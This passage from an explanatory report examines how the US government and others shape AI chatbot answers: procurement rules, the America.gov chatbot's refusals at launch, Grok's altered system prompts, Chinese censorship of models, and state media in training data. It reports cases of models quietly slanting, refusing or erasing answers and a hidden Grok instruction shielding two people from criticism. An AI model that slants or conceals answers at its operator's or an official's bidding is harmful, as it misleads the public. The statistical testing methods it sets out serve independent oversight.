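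A shorter schedule isn't necessarily interference. Countries with access to the same studies recommend different vaccines, partly because their disease rates, health systems and budgets differ, and a government can reasonably weigh these factors differently from its predecessor. But Trump also publicly blamed childhood vaccines for the rise in autism, according to *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026). The order does not mention autism, and the White House did not answer Seitz and Armour's questions about what research had informed the president's views. If autism was the real reason for the order, it depends on a claim that the evidence contradicts, even if its comparison with other countries is accurate.

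## How does the US government influence what AI models say?

Health officials could rewrite CDC pages because their department controls the agency. Private companies own most AI models, so the government has to influence what the models say indirectly, mainly through the conditions it sets as a buyer.

The main conditions come from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. Under the order, agencies may buy only LLMs that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles" of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Its stated reason is that developers themselves had been distorting facts. Its first example is a model that "changed the race or sex of historical figures", including the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, when users asked for pictures.

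The order doesn't name the model, but its description matches Google's Gemini. In February 2024, users found that Gemini would draw German soldiers from 1943 as Black or Asian. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

This is a fair example of the problem because Google had adjusted the results for a reason unrelated to historical evidence, and users couldn't see the adjustment. It wasn't political interference, since no official had asked for it, but the pictures were still inaccurate. Oddly, although this example involved images, the resulting rules are mandatory only for language models. For image generators, agencies need only draw on them "where practicable".

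The order also states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". It justifies its own demands by pointing out that the government is the customer.

### What agencies must ask of vendors

The order left the details to the White House budget office, whose director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-26-04 on December 11, 2025. Under the first principle, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

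The second principle requires models to be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them, as with a campaign speech, or can readily see them. The order lets vendors meet this principle partly through disclosure, for example by showing the agency the system prompt. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an "ideological dogma", while Vought omits the example and does not define the term.

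Since that date, every request for bids on an LLM has had to include terms on the two principles. Where practicable, agencies should also add these terms to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies.

An agency must ask each vendor for at least four things:

- the policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a summary of how the developer trained and tested it, often called a model card
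- guides for users
- a way for users to complain about answers that violate the principles

None of these would normally reveal a system prompt. An agency that wants more assurance can ask about the prompt, especially its instructions for handling incomplete or contradictory information. It can also ask which kinds of answer the filters block, what changes a reseller has made, and how the model performed in bias tests. One such test uses paired questions, such as a request to criticise a Republican senator and the same request about a Democrat. Vought suggests that models serving the public may need this extra scrutiny, but leaves the decision to each agency. He also advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

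The vendor gives these documents to the agency, which doesn't have to publish them. A visitor to a government chatbot could therefore be relying on answers shaped by instructions they can't read.

Agencies must also give their staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. The vendor's route for complaints about answers can be as simple as a general inbox. If a chatbot began to describe the 2020 election as disputed, an employee could report the new answer, but the memorandum provides no route for reporting the official who had asked for it.

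The main penalty for a vendor that refuses to correct a violation is losing the contract. Under the order, a vendor that loses its contract after a reasonable period to fix the problem must also pay for removing the model. Making the terms material to payment, as Vought instructs, may expose vendors to the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, which penalises false statements that are material to payment. A vendor that wrongly certified its model as neutral might face a claim under the act, although a court would first have to decide what "neutral" meant.

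The requirements do not apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow them there when they can. Models that an agency gets under a free, open-source licence are also exempt, but the agency should check them before use. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, unless the budget director decides otherwise. The executive order has no expiry date, so if the memorandum expires, agencies would still have to buy "unbiased" models but might have no current instructions for judging them.

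### One contract clause, three versions

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use to buy goods and services, so its standard terms can affect far more purchases than one agency's policy. In March 2026 it published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which went well beyond the budget office's memorandum.

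The draft gave the government a licence to use a vendor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's or developer's "discretionary policies", although vendors wouldn't have had to retrain a model to comply. If a health official had asked a chatbot to draft a web page blaming vaccines for autism, and the chatbot had refused because its developer had a policy against medical misinformation, the refusal might have breached the contract. The vendor could have defended the refusal by pointing out that the draft also required truthful answers.

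Another provision, which received less attention, would have required vendors to carry out on request, "to the maximum extent possible", any budget office directives on AI issued during the contract. The White House could thus have changed what it expected of a model's answers without negotiating new terms.

GSA published a revised draft on June 17 that limited the licence to the work described in each contract and to the model's commercially available features (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). Lawyers who specialise in government contracts disagreed about whether the ban on refusals had survived. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes it as gone, while *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare,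 2026) lists it among the largely unchanged provisions. A vendor would therefore have had trouble knowing whether its model was allowed to refuse.

The June draft was stricter about neutrality. It required that the contractor "must not intentionally introduce or embed partisan or ideological judgments" and listed ways this might happen, including through training data, retrieval and system prompts. Letson and colleagues point out that the firm that sets up a model for an agency often writes the system prompt and chooses the documents, so the ban applied well beyond the original developer.

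This clause came closer to a rule against tampering than any other federal wording on AI purchases. If an official had asked a contractor to add a partisan falsehood to a chatbot's instructions, agreeing would have broken the clause, so the contractor would have had a good reason to refuse.

GSA received more than 75 comments on its AI clause over the summer. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected, and that the "unbiased AI principles" were one of the main complaints. GSA announced the final wording on September 28 and removed most references to the principles, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments.

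| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Must ensure that the model follows both | "Reasonable efforts" to make factual answers accurate and objective |
| Ban on embedding partisan judgments | Yes | Yes, including through system prompts and retrieval | Removed |
| Notice to the government of a change that makes answers less truthful | Within seven days | Within seven days | Within seven days |
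| When the government may suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped at a percentage set for each contract | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The final clause took effect on October 19, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, adds that GSA scheduled the clause for November 6 as part of an update to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large set of standing contracts. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its normal regulations that it can adopt before completing a formal rulemaking. That rulemaking is still to come, so the wording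 could change again.

In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of the principles and said it reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and in a contract. But GSA can't cancel an executive order, so agencies still have to buy models that follow the principles, and vendors must still supply related documents and testing methods on request.

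The removal also left contractors with less protection from political pressure, which its supporters seem to have overlooked. A contractor under pressure to slant a chatbot can no longer cite a GSA ban on partisan system prompts and would have to rely on the duty to make reasonable efforts at accuracy. That duty helps if the official wants a false statement, but much less if the official wants true statements chosen to favour one party.

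### Tests that vendors cannot see

GSA's March draft let the government use its own benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for scoring answers, to test a model at any time without having to show the vendor the questions or the scoring method. According to Pullin and colleagues, the June draft required the government to reveal them only when it cited bias as the reason for acting against a vendor.

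Some secrecy is sensible, because a developer that has seen the test questions can train a model to pass them without making it more accurate elsewhere. But an agency can keep the questions secret and still publish the standard it will use to judge the answers. For example, it could announce that it will check answers about climate against the latest scientific assessments, and keep only the wording of each question private. BSA, a software industry group, asked GSA to use widely available evaluation methods in place of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards".

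The final clause, as Will reported, still lets the government run automated tests of how biased, safe and truthful a model is. The tests can also look for "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government decides to measure. Both drafts also instructed vendors to check the system's output regularly against "verified factual sources", without specifying who would verify them.

The June draft protected vendors from sudden termination by giving them written notice and a chance to fix the problem first, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The government also had to explain the basis for its decision. But the final clause lets the government suspend its use of a model at any time, whether or not it has found anything wrong. A vendor worried about losing a large customer might well change an answer before any official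 had to threaten termination.

The duty to report changes is more promising. A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that increases bias or makes answers less truthful. In the March draft, the notice had to describe the change and its purpose, which is much of what a useful change log would contain. But the notice goes to the government, so if an official had requested the change, the contractor would be reporting it to the organisation that asked for it.

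### May a buyer specify the truth?

Critics of these rules argue that undefined terms let the buyer decide what is true. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias. But she told Will she was concerned that the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" could be used to reject whatever the government had decided to call ideological.

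Neutrality is especially hard to define. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that neutrality is impossible in theory, because a moderate opinion between left and right is also a political position. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* finds no widely accepted definition but recommends that developers reduce bias as far as they can. If neither experts nor the contract can settle what neutrality means, an official with the power to suspend the model will in practice decide.

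The usual reply is that a buyer may specify what it buys. The government sets conditions for its aircraft and office software, and it has no duty to pay for a chatbot that lectures people who ask about their pensions. A company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract. Contracts also often use loose words such as "reasonable", and courts apply them.

This reply is convincing for many features of a chatbot. An agency can reasonably require short answers, citations, a polite tone and no opinions on abortion. The reply is much weaker for facts. A hospital can require thermometers that read in Celsius, but it can't specify what temperatures they will show. Also, the people who rely on a public chatbot's answers are not the ones who agreed to its specification.

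The two principles can also conflict. A truthful model has to answer that Joe Biden won the 2020 election, yet an official who disputes the result might call that answer partisan. Vought doesn't rank the principles, so a vendor has no rule for such a case. GSA's final wording is better because it keeps the duty of accuracy and drops the ban on ideological judgments. However, the tests for "unsolicited ideological content" could bring the conflict back.

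The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty has a similar weakness. It applies where reliable information is "contradictory", and since November 2025 the CDC's page on vaccines and autism has contradicted the research. An agency could cite that page as a reason for a model to hedge. A vendor could reply that the page isn't reliable, but it would have to make that argument to the government that published the page.

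Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, considers the final clause "a better balance" than the drafts. He still thinks it leaves an official some room to "attempt to force the hand of a vendor", which seems right. Asking for accuracy is reasonable, and even a loosely worded requirement could work if a court or an independent laboratory applied it. The greater danger is that one agency can choose the test, grade the results in private and suspend the product, and nobody outside the agency can check whether it was enforcing accuracy or its own preferences.

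### Influence over models the government does not buy

Some federal measures go beyond procurement. On the day Vought issued his memorandum, Trump signed a separate executive order aimed at state AI laws. The order directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". In July 2026 the FTC put forward a proposal on what it called the "suppression of accuracy".

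The idea rests on ordinary deception law. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. A company that advertised accurate answers while secretly training its model to give inaccurate ones would clearly meet that test, regardless of its politics.

This reasoning is harder to extend to state laws. Trump's order gave the example of Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it might force a company to make a model produce false results to avoid treating groups differently. But such laws mainly concern decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to. An employer can change how it selects people for interview without making a model state anything untrue. If a company did adjust a model's results to comply, it could tell its customers, which would remove most of the deception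 and leave the state law in place. The FTC can't settle the question alone, because courts decide whether federal law overrides a state's.

A federal policy against suppressing accuracy would also require someone to judge which answers are accurate. In procurement, that judgement directly affects only what the government buys. The FTC can investigate products sold to everyone, which is in some tension with the 2025 order's promise to hesitate before regulating private models.

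Technical guidance is a less visible form of influence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, which gives voluntary advice on finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. The administration's AI Action Plan, released on the same day as Executive Order 14319, instructs NIST to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

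Deleting a word from NIST's framework could affect the accuracy of AI models, because companies use the framework to decide what to test. GSA's March draft also required system documentation consistent with NIST's guidelines. If the guidelines no longer mention misinformation, a vendor can follow them fully without checking whether its model spreads any. However, the deletion doesn't alter any finding about the climate, and deciding which risks to emphasise is arguably a policy choice.

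### Duties for vendors, few for officials

Nearly all of these rules govern what vendors do. Agencies have to request documents, include the right contract terms and collect complaints about answers. Vought doesn't forbid officials to ask for a false or slanted answer, and he doesn't require them to record requests to change an answer. By contrast, President Obama's 2009 memorandum began from the concern that political officials might alter scientists' findings.

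The gap is widest when an agency configures a model itself. An agency can have good reasons to write its own system instructions, such as limiting a chatbot to questions about taxes. But GSA's June ban on partisan system prompts applied to "the contractor", so an official who typed a partisan instruction into the agency's settings without involving the vendor would not have broken it. The order on gold standard science may cover that official, since it requires employees' statements about science to match the evidence, but a political appointee handles complaints under it.

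Vendors may also be unable to tell the public about a government request. GSA's March draft treated modifications made specifically for the government as the government's confidential information. The final clause adds the term "government usage context", which covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what its priorities are. The purpose is to protect sensitive information, such as a log of an intelligence analyst's questions, but an email asking a vendor to soften an answer about hurricanes might also fit the definition.

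The March draft required systems to summarise the steps behind an answer and link to the documents they had retrieved, and the June draft kept a similar requirement. An inspector general could use those records to find out whether a chatbot had stopped using a particular climate page, but the records wouldn't necessarily show who had removed the page from the collection or why.

A vendor that receives an improper request can argue that its contract requires it to make reasonable efforts at accuracy. Constitutional limits on government pressure may give it a second argument. To use either, it would have to refuse a customer that can suspend the product at any time. Neil Jacobs was in a similar position in 2019, when he believed his job was at stake if he refused the Commerce Department.

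## Has political interference with AI answers been observed, and how could it be proved?

If a contractor slanted a chatbot under pressure from an official, the public would probably see only the changed answers. America.gov's chatbot began refusing questions about the 2020 election on the day it opened, but people outside the government have seen only its responses, and no one has shown that officials deliberately caused the refusals. The evidence is stronger for Grok and for Chinese models. The developer xAI admitted that unauthorised political changes were made to Grok's instructions, and the Chinese government publishes rules on what models may not say.

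### America.gov's first two days

*America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's National Design Studio built America.gov and that GSA runs it. GSA announced the final wording of its AI contract clause the day before the site launched. For now the site answers questions and links to official pages. From 2027 people should be able to use it to apply for services such as Medicare and passports, so many may come to rely on it whatever they think of its answers.

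On the day of the launch, September 29, 2026, reporters asked the chatbot about claims that President Trump often makes, and it cited federal records against many of them. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, describes asking about Trump's claim that grocery prices had come way down. The chatbot replied, citing Bureau of Labor Statistics data, that they had not fallen sharply since January 2025. It also contradicted Trump's statement, made at an August event on vaccines, that the country was "requiring 72 jabs" for children. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) lists other corrections that CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale found on subjects including foreign affairs and inflation.

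The refusals began before Trump had finished speaking at the launch event. The news agency AFP asked about voter fraud in the 2020 election on both days. On Tuesday the chatbot answered that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. On Wednesday it replied that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Other people's results were less consistent:

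| When | Question | Response | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday morning | Grocery prices | Answered | Legum |
| Tuesday, during the launch | The 2020 election, Trump's impeachment and felony convictions | Refused | Weissert |
| Tuesday afternoon | Grocery prices | Refused | Legum |
| Tuesday evening | Similar questions | Answered | Legum |
| Wednesday, about 9:15 a.m. | The 2020 winner, the January 6 attack, Barack Obama's birthplace | Refused | Lotz |
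| Wednesday | The 2020 winner, asked from Arkansas | Answered | Lotz |
| Wednesday | Whether Trump inherited the worst inflation in history | Refused | Raw Story |
| Wednesday | Whether inflation under President Biden was the worst ever | Answered | The Straits Times |
| Wednesday afternoon | The 2020 winner, January 6, Obama's birthplace | Answered | Lotz |

The White House told reporters that America.gov would "continue to be updated" to provide accurate and reliable federal information. A slightly different version, in an unsigned email that Raw Story quoted, also promised more features. Neither version confirms or denies that someone had changed the chatbot to stop it contradicting the president. GSA did not immediately respond when Lotz asked about the site's guardrails, the limits on what its chatbot will discuss. The chatbot replied, "I cannot share or reconstruct internal instructions".

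Some coverage claimed more than the evidence supported. *Fortune* ran the Associated Press story under a headline saying that the White House had made the chatbot stop answering, but nothing in Weissert's text shows this. Legum wrote that the chatbot "was censored", which he inferred from the sequence of answers. Dale wrote more cautiously that the administration "appears to have changed" it. None of these accounts includes an email, a settings file or a witness.

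### Could the refusals have been innocent?

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, gave Lotz several harmless explanations. The simplest is that the answer to a borderline question can go either way by chance.

Chance explains Wednesday's mix of responses better than it explains the order of events. If the chatbot had been refusing a steady share of these questions all along, some refusals should have appeared before the launch event. The published accounts of those first hours contain many answers and no refusals. However, the reporters were looking for contradictions and may not have thought an early refusal worth mentioning.

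Another possible explanation is the site's two underlying models. If the site sends some questions to Google's Gemini and others to Grok, and the two treat political subjects differently, two people could get different responses at the same time. Engineers might also have changed the share of questions going to each model just to cope with launch-day traffic, which would look much like a new rule on politics to anyone outside the project.

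America.gov may also store an answer and reuse it for up to two hours. One chance refusal could therefore reach everyone who asked the same question during that time and look like a policy. But storage can't explain why the chatbot first refused, and it would probably take several such accidents to produce refusals of several different questions. Storage could also hide a real change, because some users would keep receiving old answers after an official had ordered new ones.

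The wording of the question also mattered. In Jacksonville, Florida, one of Lotz's colleagues asked who won the 2020 election, then asked what federal sources say about who won, and got different responses. Wording may also explain the conflicting results on inflation, since Dale and AFP asked slightly different questions.

The best evidence of a common cause is the wording of the refusals. On Wednesday Lotz and AFP both got the reply that the chatbot did not provide "political commentary", which suggests that an instruction or filter caused both refusals. But that instruction could have been in place since the launch, with the models applying it unevenly. Rumman Chowdhury, founding director of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that the cause could be either probability or guardrails that align answers with what the president wants.

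Even a deliberate change need not be political interference. By Tuesday, Senator Adam Schiff and other Democratic politicians were sharing the chatbot's answers. Schiff posted one as "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". A cautious GSA employee might have tightened a general rule against political commentary to keep the site out of a partisan argument, then loosened it after finding that it blocked ordinary questions. Whether an agency may set such limits depends partly on whether it does so in advance and for whole subjects. The refusal to answer about grocery prices is the hardest to defend this way, because the government publishes those figures every month and reporting them is not commentary.

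### Grok's changed instructions

The evidence about Grok is better because outsiders could read the instructions. In February 2025 users got Grok to display its system prompt and found the line "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the line was genuine. He said an employee had added it without asking for approval and that the company had since removed it.

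Musk was working in the Trump administration at the time, so the line shielded two people in government from criticism. If either had asked for it, this would have been political interference. xAI said the employee acted alone, and the public has had to take the company's word for that.

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI, the company behind Grok, said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". It didn't name the person or explain the motive. Afterwards xAI began publishing Grok's prompts, which later allowed Neumann and colleagues to follow the July changes line by line.

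In July the owner's wishes were easier to see. After Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer "idiotic" and promised to fix it in the morning. By the next day Grok was naming low birth rates instead, the *New York Times* reported in September 2025. Its reporters also asked Grok a set of political questions under different versions of its published instructions. They found that the July changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right and some to the left.

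That evidence is unusually strong because a named person objected to an answer and promised to change it, the answer changed within a day, and the instructions were on record. Musk had left the administration by then, so he was acting as a private owner adjusting his own product, not as an official interfering with it. But an investigator looking into America.gov would also want the complaint, the instruction and the time of each.

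### State censorship of Chinese models

China's government openly requires developers to control political answers. Rules that took effect in August 2023 oblige AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. A technical standard issued in 2024, which companies use when they register a model with regulators, requires developers to keep a list of at least 500 questions the model should refuse and another of at least 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on the refusal list and no more than 5 percent of those on the other list.

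The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system and history. A developer can't block those subjects, so it has to make sure the model's answers are acceptable. Counting refusals would therefore miss some political influence. It would also miss political influence on a US government chatbot if the chatbot kept answering questions about hurricanes or vaccines but began to hedge.

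The Chinese company DeepSeek also gave outsiders a way to find out where the censorship happened when it released its R1 model for anyone to download. After R1 became popular in January 2025, users of the company's app saw it start to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, then erase the text and replace it with a refusal, which pointed to an output filter. People who ran the model on their own computers avoided that filter but still got refusals or the Chinese government's position on some subjects, so the developer's training must have shaped those answers too.

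In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published tests of DeepSeek's models. It found that they repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. The figure calls for some caution because the center belongs to a rival government and chose the narratives itself. Still, a US agency has shown that it can test a model for government influence, and it could use much the same method to test America.gov.

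Political interference is easier to prove in Chinese models, because the published rules establish the motive and testers only have to show that a model complies. No US rule requires chatbots to stop contradicting the president, so a tester of US models would have to start with only their answers as evidence.

### How many answers would show a change?

The reports on America.gov describe only a few attempts at each question, too few to distinguish a new rule from chance. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot five times on Monday who won the 2020 election and gets no refusals, then asks five more times on Tuesday and gets three. That rise looks like a new rule, but it could happen by chance if the chatbot refuses the question only some of the time.

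If nothing changed between Monday and Tuesday, the three refusals fell among the ten answers at random. There are 120 ways to choose which three answers are refusals, and in 10 of them all three fall on Tuesday, a probability of about 8 percent. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, in its two-sided form also counts the equally unlikely case of three refusals on Monday and none on Tuesday, which raises the probability to about 17 percent. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in six, which is far too often to justify accusing anyone of tampering.

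Now suppose, again with invented figures, that the tester asks 100 times on each day and gets 5 refusals on Monday and 30 on Tuesday. The overall refusal rate is 17.5 percent. Dividing the gap between the two days by the variation that chance would normally produce gives a number called z:

$$z = \frac{0.30 - 0.05}{\sqrt{0.175 \times 0.825 \times \left(\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{100}\right)}} \approx 4.65$$

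If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about three times in a million. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, even though the refusal rate rose by only 25 percentage points, compared with 60 in the smaller test.

Both calculations assume that every answer is independent, but copies of a stored answer are not. If the site stores one refusal and serves copies of it for the next nine requests, the tester records ten refusals even though the model generated only one. If every answer in the larger test had come from a group of ten identical copies like this, the 200 attempts would contain about as much information as 20, and the same percentages would give a z of roughly 1.5. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 14 percent of the time.

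A tester can get around this by leaving more than two hours between rounds. Asking twenty wordings of a question in each of five rounds spread over a day would yield 100 answers with less risk of copies. The tester has to use the same wordings before and after the suspected change, since a new wording can alter the response by itself. Comparing each wording's results with its own earlier results is also safer, because answers to one wording tend to resemble each other.

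Large-scale testing is practical. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation and extremism, checked 400 answers per model to questions about US elections, including some about voting in ten particular states. Of the responses to its general English-language questions, 29 percent had faults such as inaccuracy or missing information. Because ordinary errors are so common, a single wrong answer from a government chatbot is weak evidence of tampering.

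Large tests can produce false alarms by chance. Someone who tracked 200 questions and flagged every change that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time could expect to flag up to ten even if nobody had altered the chatbot. The usual precautions are to choose the important questions in advance and to repeat the test whenever one of the answers seems to have changed. The people grading the answers also shouldn't know which ones came from before the change, since they have to decide whether a half-answer counts as a refusal.

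Timing is harder to fix, because a tester needs results from before a change to measure it, and America.gov had been open for a few hours at most when the refusals started. To detect the next change, outside groups would have to test the site regularly, even when nothing seems wrong.

### Where did the change happen?

Control questions help to narrow down the cause, because their answers should stay the same unless the model has changed more broadly. A tester who suspects a rule about the 2020 election might ask who won in 2016, how to renew a passport, and what the public record shows about a fact that embarrasses Democrats.

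To continue the invented example, suppose the model's refusals to answer questions about the 2020 election rose from 5 to 30 in 100, while refusals about 2016 rose from 4 to 6. A general rule against discussing elections should have affected both, so this result would suggest something aimed at 2020 or at claims of fraud. If both had risen to about 30, a general rule would be more likely. Asking about facts awkward for Democrats would help to distinguish a rule against discussing politics from one that protects a single party.

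The tester should also put the same questions to Gemini and Grok outside the government site. If they still answer there, the cause is probably something the site's operators control. People used DeepSeek's downloadable model in the same way, to separate the effects of the app's filter from those of the model's training.

| What the tester finds | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| More refusals about 2020 only | A narrow instruction or filter |
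| More refusals about all elections | A general limit on political subjects |
| More refusals about passports too | A technical fault or a broad update |
| More refusals on America.gov, but none from the same models elsewhere | The site's instructions, filters, documents or choice of model |
| More refusals from the same models everywhere | A change by the developer |
| A new answer that matches a newly edited federal page | A change by the agency that publishes the page |

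These comparisons are imperfect because the site may use a different version of Gemini or Grok from the public one, and users can't tell which model wrote an answer. The outside model also won't have the site's collection of federal documents. A tester can partly make up for this by giving it the pages that America.gov cites, but it would still lack any documents that the site left out.

### From a change to a motive

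Suppose this testing showed that America.gov's operators had introduced a narrow filter on the 2020 election at noon on a particular day. An official might have ordered it to protect the president, an engineer might have added it without being asked, or a contractor might have installed an off-the-shelf filter whose list of sensitive subjects happened to include election fraud. Only the first case is clearly political interference, but the refusals would look identical in all three, so more testing could not show which had happened.

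In the older cases, investigators established motives from testimony and records such as Philip Cooney's memo on the industry-funded climate paper and Mick Mulvaney's email about the Dorian forecasters. The equivalent records for America.gov would be the system prompts and filter rules in force on September 29 and 30, the share of questions sent to each model, and any messages between the White House and GSA about the chatbot's answers. If the settings stayed the same throughout, the innocent explanations would become much more convincing. If someone changed them during the launch event, the messages might show who asked for the change and why.

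Reporters can request such records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the process has become slower and less reliable. Shaw (2026), in *Is There Anyone Who Can Respond to My FOIA Requests?*, reports that more than 600 of the federal employees who handle information and privacy requests have resigned or been fired since Trump's second term began, and describes bounced emails and broken request portals. A request also helps only if the agency kept the record. The first draft of NOAA's Dorian statement was lost, and a system prompt is just as easy to overwrite.

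## What should count as accurate when official sources are disputed or have been changed?

Even a complete record of a chatbot's settings would reveal nothing if officials had changed only the web pages it draws on. The CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism in November 2025 on the orders of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. An official chatbot could pass the new text on to the public in four steps:

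1. The CDC posts the statement that studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism", a line quoted in CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*.
2. The chatbot's software copies the new page into its collection, replacing the old one.
3. A parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, and the search ranks this page near the top because it covers exactly that question.
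4. The model, which has instructions to answer only from official sources, replies that studies have not ruled out a link, and cites the page.

A fact-checker who followed the citation would find that the answer matched the page. But the answer would still mislead readers about the evidence, even though nobody had changed the model, its instructions or its filters.

The last step isn't certain, because the model also learned from other medical writing in training and might add that large studies have found no link. It might also retrieve other federal pages. One researcher told The Transmitter that, apart from the vaccine update, most of the CDC's information on autism was accurate. A deployer that dropped the whole CDC website to avoid that update would therefore lose many good answers.

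Published tests don't show how much the CDC's edit to its page changed chatbots' answers. Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some right and some wrong. Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. But America.gov opened ten months after the edit, so there are no earlier answers to compare with these.

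HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) describes an audit from before the edit. In February 2025, researchers asked five popular chatbots about subjects including vaccines and cancer, and two experts rated nearly half of the answers as problematic. The results are a useful baseline only if someone puts the same questions to comparable chatbots again.

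A tester could measure the effect of the edit more directly by giving a model an archived copy of the old page, asking it about vaccines and autism a hundred times, and then doing the same with the new page. This would work even though nobody tested America.gov before the edit.

### State media in training data

Governments can also influence a model through the text it learns from. The best evidence comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, who ran five studies on China and one across 37 other countries. They first examined about 189 million Chinese-language documents from CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of these (1.64 percent) shared long passages with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language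 Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the proportion ranged from about 3 to 24 percent.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave extra training to Llama 2, a small model that anyone can download. They trained separate versions on scripted news, on unscripted state-controlled news about the same topics and dates, and on ordinary Chinese web text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time; 50 percent would have meant no change. The other two kinds of text shifted the answers in the same direction, but less.

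The original Llama 2 model answered that China was an autocracy, but after further training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democracy. However, Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, so each new article probably affected it more than it would affect a large commercial model.

The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read unlabelled pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, their judgments split about evenly. When an LLM did the judging, the figure was 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus.

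In the 37-country study, models also tended to describe a government more favourably in its country's language if that country's press was less free. This is only a correlation, and Chinese writers might describe China more favourably than foreigners do even without state control. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive. The Llama experiment makes their explanation more convincing because it compared scripted news with other Chinese text.

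Developers can try to filter out state media. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how one developer filtered Russian state propaganda, and refers to websites that Latvia's media regulator has restricted. However, only 12 percent of the matching Chinese documents came from a known government or news site, so a list of banned sites would have missed most of them. A developer that relies on a regulator's list also lets one government decide which of another government's statements a model may learn from.

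The state media available for training has also become less independent. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that outlets under government editorial control produced 39 percent of the state-media pages in English-language web collections in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. These are shares of state media, not of the whole web, but state media made up as much as 17.8 percent of all web text in Uyghur.

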